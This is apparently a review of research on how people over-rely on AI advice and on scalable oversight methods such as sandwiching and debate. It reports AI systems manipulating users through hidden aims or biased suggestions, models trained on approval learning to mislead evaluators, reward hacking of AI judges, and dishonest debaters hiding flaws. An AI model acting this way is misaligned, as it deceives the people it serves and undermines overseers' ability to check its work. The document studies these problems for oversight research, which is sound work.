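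The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. Multiplying the odds by five would raise a 20% chance to about 56%. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Adding explicit manipulation techniques did not reliably increase the effect.

Most participants still considered these advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two versions helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. For emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. Participants making emotional decisions called one of the advisers working against them helpful almost as often as the neutral one, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys could easily miss the problem. Some participants did mention, unprompted, that the adviser might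 have an ulterior motive.

The researchers had designated a best option, so following these advisers counts as over-reliance, at least for the financial decisions. It is less obvious that a quarrel with a friend has one objectively best response. The choices were hypothetical, and people might compare products more carefully before spending their own money. No adviser in the experiment declared its aim, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from hiding the aim.

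### Writing assistants with opinions

AI can influence people's opinions without giving them advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to favour one side. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their opinions in a survey afterwards had shifted the same way.

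The assistant influenced even people who took several minutes over their posts, so the effect can't be explained only by people in a hurry accepting suggestions to finish sooner. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text influenced participants' opinions less than using the writing assistant did, so the content of the suggestions cannot explain the whole effect. Writing a post with the suggestions seems to add to it, perhaps because people come to believe what they have just written. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

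### What careful reading would change

Careful reading removes influence that depends on a mistake the reader can find. Someone who compared four fitness trackers against their own budget and needs would usually see that the adviser had recommended a poor one, and someone who checked the claims in a political conversation could discard the false ones. Both checks require a source other than the AI and enough time to use it.

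Sound arguments would still influence people who checked them, because checking gives people more reason to accept them. Nobody has measured how much of the 21-point shift in the experiment by Velez and colleagues would remain if participants fully checked the arguments, but there is no reason to expect it to be zero.

The analysts' experiment is harder to classify. Analysts who read the agent's argument closely would have found no error, because the agent was honest and its option was defensible. KIberblick quotes the researchers as attributing the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". Analysts would have had to look for the case it left out, as the flood-planning councillors would have to look for options the AI never mentioned. After hearing both sides, some analysts would have chosen differently and others would have kept the agent's option for reasons they could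 defend. Hearing both sides would probably have reduced the 72-point effect substantially, but the experiment gives no way to estimate by how much.

The failure of warnings is a bad sign for writing assistants. Writers can know about a bias without examining each suggestion, and those who write out their own view first might be harder to influence. But the suggestions arrive a few words at a time, as possible endings to the writer's own sentences, so writers rarely have a complete argument on the screen to examine.

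## Experiments on explanations, sources and interface design

Warnings did not protect writers from a biased assistant, so researchers have also tried changing what people see. They have added reasons for the AI's answer or links to its sources, or withheld the answer until people gave their own. These changes often affect how frequently people follow the AI, but less often improve people's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these two effects.

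Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes/no questions, and people follow half of its answers, regardless of whether those answers are right. People will then be right 50% of the time. If a more persuasive display led them to follow 90% of the answers, just as indiscriminately, their accuracy would rise to 74%, but they would catch only one in ten of the AI's mistakes instead of one in two.

### Explanations that persuade

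By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was nearly always more accurate than the people using it. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people agree with it more would have improved their scores.

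Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered questions from the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was highlighting of the words or sentences that supported the answer, and for the law school questions it was a short written argument. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right.

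On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. With a highlighted explanation, they scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence in any of the three tasks. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

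The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. For example, the AI wrongly rated a book review as positive when it began with praise but ended with criticism. A reader who saw only the praise highlighted might have accepted that rating. Showing both sides made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy, because people who doubt an answer still have to find the right one.

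AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also gave explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not significantly different.

### From thinking first to checking cheaply

An interface could make people think about explanations instead of simply accepting them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs, known as cognitive forcing, on decisions about nutrition. The designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did, but the study also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the designs, although they may have had less need of them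 than others.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offered a different account of why explanations fail. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of solving the problem themselves and the benefit of getting it right. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier or more worthwhile. The experiments used mazes. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can trace a route that an AI has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall.

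Fok and Weld generalised this in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), arguing that explanations seldom help a person and an AI together outperform either working alone. According to the summary of their argument in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer. The highlighted words in a beer review don't allow this, because a reader still has to read the whole review to know whether it is positive. Most explanations of a loan decision wouldn't either. They might list the borrower's income and debts, but that wouldn't prove that the borrower will repay.

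### Links and contradictions

A link to a reliable source should pass Fok and Weld's test, since the reader can use it to check the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared links with explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI named Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

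| Shown with Theta's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 0.7 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 0.8 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 1.2 |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 1.1 |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links without explanations made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Because Theta was right half the time, people needed a ratio above 1 to be more accurate than it was, and they reached that only when they had links. The ratios were low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones.

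The display that is best for catching errors would not always produce the highest scores. If people rejected answers at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 69% with links alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. Explanations would produce higher scores than links only because they persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. People chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Those who clicked still got 63% of these questions wrong, although all the links were real and relevant. People could do worse with an AI that invents its sources, or cites pages that don't support its claims,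 than with one that cites nothing. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and doctors in an experiment described earlier resisted wrong answers less often when those answers came with a citation.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

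### Showing how the AI's parts voted

Mishra and colleagues tested another kind of transparency in a study of used-car prices. They had GPT-5.1 judge whether each asking price was "reasonable" or "overpriced" three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. All 240 participants saw the verdict based on both, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some also saw written explanations, and some saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations.

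People who saw only the combined verdict rejected 43.8% of wrong verdicts and 32.2% of right ones, a ratio of about 1.4. Those who saw everything rejected 35.4% of wrong verdicts and 22.6% of right ones, a ratio of about 1.6. With two possible answers and an AI that is right 75% of the time, rejecting verdicts improves accuracy only if this ratio is above 3 (the rejection-ratio condition). The first group was right 61.8% of the time and the second 66.9%, so both would have done better by following every verdict.

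The second group improved almost entirely by agreeing with the AI more often. It followed about ten percentage points more of the right verdicts than the first group did, and eight points more of the wrong ones. The ratio rose because both rejection rates fell by similar amounts, which reduced the smaller rate by a larger proportion. The ratio can therefore rise, and people can come closer to the AI's accuracy, while they catch fewer of its mistakes.

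Showing the separate verdicts changed people's behaviour only when those verdicts agreed. In those cases, it raised the share of right verdicts that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong verdicts that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation even though all the verdicts came from one model, much like Goldman's novice who counts the guru's followers as independent witnesses.

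Showing participants when the photographs and the specifications disagreed made almost no difference. That might change in a system where disagreement does predict errors, particularly if people learned this from feedback. Participants in this experiment received no feedback and no guidance on what a disagreement meant.

### A heart-sound AI that stops working

Hospitals could easily ask doctors to record their own judgement before they see an AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this form of cognitive forcing with an AI that gradually stopped working. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, which were also displayed visually, and classified them as normal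 or abnormal.

Before the task began, the researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests. It was then right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The participants did not learn which answers were right.

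Average accuracy fell from 81.5% on the first ten recordings to 58.3% on the last ten, where the AI was always wrong and participants followed it about 42% of the time. Participants did worse than the AI at first. Later they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided, judging by the answers the second group gave before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of those initial answers did not fall significantly as the AI got worse.

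Answering first did not improve accuracy overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that it would help. On the last ten recordings, the people who answered first did worse, scoring 52.1% against 64.6% for the others. Their confidence in their own first answers fell during the experiment, and sooner than their trust in the AI did, even though those answers stayed about as accurate. The researchers suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. Answering first protects people from anchoring on the AI's answer, but it gives them no new evidence about which answer is right when the two conflict.

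Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. The early decline would have been hard to detect. Someone who was right on 75% of recordings, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about three of the first ten and four or five of the next ten, a difference that would be easy to put down to chance. On the last ten they would disagree on seven or eight, which should have been much harder to miss.

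The experiment had only 24 people in each group. The recordings always came in the same order of AI reliability, so tiredness may have affected the results. The last ten also combined a useless AI with mismatched pictures, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, and that explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect on physicians. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation may well reduce deference in some settings, but the heart-sound trial is a reason not to count on it when an AI fails.

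### Warnings and silence

The easiest remedy to implement is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people respond to plausible but false AI answers, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, for instance, medical students used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, and a warning that it can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its advice. Skitka found much the same in the 1990s with the word "Verify".

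A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help people tell which answers to reject. At best, it could make them follow fewer answers, correct and incorrect alike. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people saw a standing disclaimer, highlighting on words the model was unsure about, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each remedy reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but in general none improved appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to follow the AI.

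More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues found that telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them find its errors on three kinds of task. This fits Bastani and Cachon's argument that predictable weaknesses make an AI easier to oversee. The evidence is thin, though, and Blanchard and colleagues note that most studies record only people's final decisions. Those records don't show whether a person who accepted a wrong answer never doubted it or checked it and missed the error.

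An AI could withhold doubtful answers instead of warning people about them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react to this by analysing the choices of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised some people every time, while for others it displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions, after the researchers had explained that it would advise only when its input seemed beneficial. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

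Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, those with the selective AI accepted its advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those whose AI always gave advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower with the selective AI, at 68.1% compared with 73.4%. The self-described experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice, because their acceptance of it fell over time. They also reported less mental effort with the selective AI, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for an increase in acceptance of only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the effect needs another explanation.

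Every recommendation in this experiment was sound and the AI stayed silent at random, so the experiment measured people's willingness to accept advice. It can't show whether they would become better at spotting wrong answers. An AI that stayed silent when it was likely to be wrong would help more simply, by giving people fewer wrong answers to spot.

### Keeping the judgements apart

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that people decide without seeing the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers tested this by recombining more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. The procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice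 in all ten datasets, and by 4.45 percentage points overall.

The independent tiebreaker helped by accepting more of the AI's correct answers, though it caught fewer of the AI's errors. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first answer, people who saw its advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, accepting more of its answers improved overall accuracy. An organisation that cared most about catching the AI's errors might still prefer to show people the AI's advice.

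In these disagreements, people who saw the AI's advice rejected 80% of its wrong answers and 66% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.2. Tiebreakers rejected 47% and 29%, a ratio of 1.6. Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if this ratio exceeds the AI's odds of being right, which were also about 1.6, since it was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. On these averages, the procedure was roughly as accurate as the AI alone, while people who saw the AI's advice were three or four percentage points less accurate.

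In principle, separate judgements could do better than this, because the procedure overrules the AI only when two people both disagree with it. If each person is right with probability *p* and everyone's mistakes are unrelated, both people reject a wrong answer with probability *p*² and a right one with probability (1 − *p*)². The ratio is then

[*p* / (1 − *p*)]²

For an AI that is 95% accurate, the ratio must be above 19. Two people could achieve this if each were right more than about 81% of the time, whereas one person who always substituted their own answer would have to be right more than 95% of the time. The real requirement is higher because people and AI often find the same cases difficult, as the tiebreakers' poor results on the AI's mistakes suggest.

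The procedure also needs more staff. In the ten datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases required a second person, while the people who received advice worked alone. Berger and colleagues suggest saving scarce senior experts for these disputed cases. The tiebreakers did not know that they were settling a dispute, and people who did know might decide differently. The procedure also requires people with some skill at the task. People were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, and on that task AI advice with explanations sometimes gave better results than the procedure.

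### Whether explanations describe the model's reasoning

The experiments described so far treat an explanation as a reason to believe an answer. Many people also read it as an account of how the AI reached that answer, and researchers call an explanation "faithful" if that account is accurate. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine took its explanations to be at least somewhat faithful, especially when they came in numbered steps or with sources. Several participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

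To write Theta's explanations for the main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT gave reasons for both, but those reasons cannot have led it to the answers, because the researchers had already chosen the answers. Kim and colleagues cite other research finding that language models' explanations often don't match the process behind their answers. Users cannot check whether an explanation matches that process, and even developers find it very difficult.

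An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the AI reached its answer. A route through a maze is easy to check however the AI found it, and the agent in Anthropic's experiment gave its analysts sound arguments for options chosen by coin flip. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which even a faithful explanation could be unhelpful. Showing people how a model made its predictions could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model instead of the case.

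Someone deciding whether to accept one answer therefore needs a checkable explanation more than a faithful one. Faithfulness matters more to someone who oversees many decisions. If a landlord's AI gives low income as its reason for rejecting an applicant, and the applicant's income is low, the explanation passes a check. But if the real reason was the applicant's postcode, the AI may go on to reject well-paid applicants from the same area, which nobody reading the explanation would expect.

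### Models that guess

An explanation is least helpful when the model's answer was a guess. Wolczynski and colleagues, citing research by Kalai and colleagues, attribute wrong answers partly to developers optimising AI systems to respond every time, even when the response is unlikely to be right. Other researchers are training models to detect when their answers are uncertain and decline to respond.

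How much users benefit when a model guesses less depends on how much it knows and how often it guessed before. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 30, or 18 questions, and declines to answer the rest, so about a fifth of its answers are wrong. The other guesses wrongly on only 10%, or three questions, so about 4% of its answers are wrong. Switching to the second model would spare users 15 of the 18 wrong answers. With the most effective display in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rejected fewer than one in three wrong answers.

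## Experiments on checking answers beyond the checker's own ability

A link or a worked explanation helps only if the reader can follow it. When an AI knows much more than the person judging it, the judge may be able to tell only whether an answer looks right. This also affects future answers, because developers train AI systems on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are true.

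### What approval rewards

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrated the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow, and the owners see only a camera feed. Some plans would keep the diamond safe, but others would let a thief take it while the camera still showed a diamond. An AI that predicted the feed accurately would have to account for any tampering with the camera, so the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

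To train the AI to answer, the owners could start with simple cases in which they know what happened. Two very different systems would score equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match whenever people are right, as they are in all the training cases, but differ when the footage fools people, which is when the owners most need the truth. If the owners mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues claimed only that nothing in the training data rules out a human simulator, not that training would produce one.

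*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a related effect in real models. The study compared small language models before and after training that rewarded human approval or an automatic stand-in for it. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to judge answers about long passages, and ten students had ten minutes each to judge computer programs, which they could run.

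| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward based on two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

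Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the correctness of the outputs barely improved. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on outputs from before training, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and their mistakes misled people far less often.

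The models were small even by 2024 standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But a developer who measured progress by human approval would have concluded that all three models had improved. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

### Sandwiching

To test a remedy, researchers need a task that is too hard for the judges but whose answer the researchers already know. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", in which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who could not do the task alone, supervise the model using the method being tested. Experts, who take no part in the supervision, then assess the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between what non-experts achieve and what experts would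 have achieved in their place. Researchers call methods meant to close this gap "scalable oversight", because they hope the methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, tested the very simple method of letting people talk to the model. On two sets of hard questions, people with the model outscored both people alone and the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

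Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Many participants may have done well by relying on their own answer when they already knew it and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy would be more accurate than the person or the model alone, but it requires no skill at judging the model's answers, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

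Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment on subjects that people would know little about. They asked 192 people questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and grammar in Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both answers beforehand did not significantly improve overall accuracy, although it helped when the model's own answer was wrong.

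In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model had earlier given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model simply argued for the right answer. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. A model whose mistakes were consistent with each other would give people fewer of these clues.

In a second experiment, people had much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers at least $17.50 a question to research 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes each, after they had seen GPT-4's answer. Half of them also received an AI-written list of things to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while the AI's answers were right 75% of the time. Both groups were therefore no more accurate than if they had copied the AI, and their research made them more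 confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

### Debate

A second AI with an incentive to expose the first one's mistakes might help more than a list of things to look up. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person picks the winner, which training would then reward.

Suppose one debater claims that a company's 500-page accounts contain no errors. The judge can't check every page, but the opponent needs to find only one mistake. The opponent might dispute the total, then one subtotal within it, then a single entry, so that the judge has to check only that entry. The verdict then depends on that check and on the assumption that the opponent attacked the weakest point. Debate therefore depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

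In an idealised mathematical version of debate, a judge who can carry out only short calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. But the honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces versions in which an honest debater can always win in a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more.

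Neither result shows whether real people would pick the right winner. In 2018, Irving and his co-authors tested debate only on images of handwritten digits, and wrote that it would take significant research to find out whether debate worked with human judges.

#### Judges who cannot see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave two people a science fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge saw the question, the two answers and the arguments, but not the story. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the software highlighted to show that they were genuine. Most debaters were members of a university debating team, chosen as stand-ins for future AI systems that argue well.

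After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and could stop or continue. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. Raising *p* from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 points, so a round that achieved this was worth its cost of 0.05, but reading on to remove the last small doubt was not.

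The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates where the judge was wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which suggests judges would be right more often with better debaters. But when GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

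In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters. The researchers generated many versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't see the stories were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The researchers expected people who had read the stories to score at least 89%.

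They also varied how persuasive the AI was, this time with language models as judges. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, much as training for approval had done in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones.

Debate probably succeeded largely because the story was hidden from the judges. They lacked information rather than ability, and genuine quotations could supply that information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when the debaters had no hidden text to reveal, it did not consistently beat having the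 judge answer alone.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues tried letting the AI argue for the answer it preferred, as an ordinary assistant would. Debate then had no consistent advantage overall, although judges did better with it on the questions the AI got wrong.

#### Recent studies without a hidden story

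Two later studies tested people on real questions and deliberately included judges who started with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

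The single adviser failed because people often followed it even when it was wrong. They changed to the right answer 75% of the time when it correctly contradicted their first answer, but they also abandoned a right answer 51% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. People's first answers were more often right than wrong, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each of the 507 participants judged one question, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

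| Study | What the judges lacked | Accuracy before or without help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expertise | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Expertise | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

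Carro and colleagues describe their result as support for debate, and the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant. But the people who read a debate started below chance, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% if they had just become unsure and guessed. The percentages suggest that about 90 people read a debate and 80 consulted an adviser. With groups that small, 57.6% can't be reliably distinguished from guessing, or from the 48.8% accuracy of the people who consulted an adviser.

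Asking an AI directly would have produced the right answer far more often. The five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges answered between 85% and 93% of similar questions correctly without any debate. But debate is meant for situations where people have reason not to trust such answers, and a judge who is right 58% of the time is a weak safeguard there.

#### Many judges, shared mistakes

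Weak judges can still be useful in training because training can combine many verdicts. If each judge is right 58% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of 101 judges will be right about 95% of the time. Carro and colleagues found some benefit from combining even a few people's verdicts. When they weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further benefit.

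Extra judges don't help with mistakes that most people share. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, and altered how one side presented its case without changing the evidence in the story. This moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only alterations that swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary alteration would probably have less effect. But training that rewards winning would favour alterations that sway judges.

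The judges in that experiment were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so some of this gap may reflect differences in the stories' difficulty. The two figures average only about 52%, even though both debaters had the same evidence and one was defending the truth.

Judges in a debate would usually be unsure of the answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, unsure participants were persuaded by false claims about as readily as by true ones, though, unlike debate judges, they didn't hear an opponent's objections. Being confident wouldn't reliably protect judges either, since 45% of the first answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

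Developers who needed millions of verdicts would probably use AI judges for most of them, but debate has had mixed results with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant, and one small open model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Training on debates may work better than these single verdicts suggest. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared it with ordinary training on an AI judge's approval. In ordinary training, accuracy eventually collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. With debate, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there, though training on the correct answers did better. That stability would be valuable where nobody has the correct answers, because developers couldn't see a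 collapse coming and stop training in time. It is unclear from the study whether the benefit carries over to such questions.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

An honest debater can expose a flawed argument only by finding the flaw. Researchers call an argument "obfuscated" if it contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, gives the example of testing whether a number is prime.

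Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater may be sure that the number isn't prime, because some tests show this without finding the factors. But to win, it has to identify the false claim, which would require factoring the number. If it picks a claim at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

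The judge can't side with a debater just for insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Asking where the mistake is doesn't expose the dishonest debater, since neither debater has to be able to locate a mistake to make the claim.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy, one debater, the "prover", still breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the "estimator", gives each claim a probability of being true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

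In the example, the estimator could rate each claim as 99.9% likely. A prover that doesn't know which range contains the factor can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, so the estimator no longer loses for failing to find the flaw. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, each estimate will be off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of claims. With 1,000 claims, the error is at most one in a million per claim and 0.1% in total.

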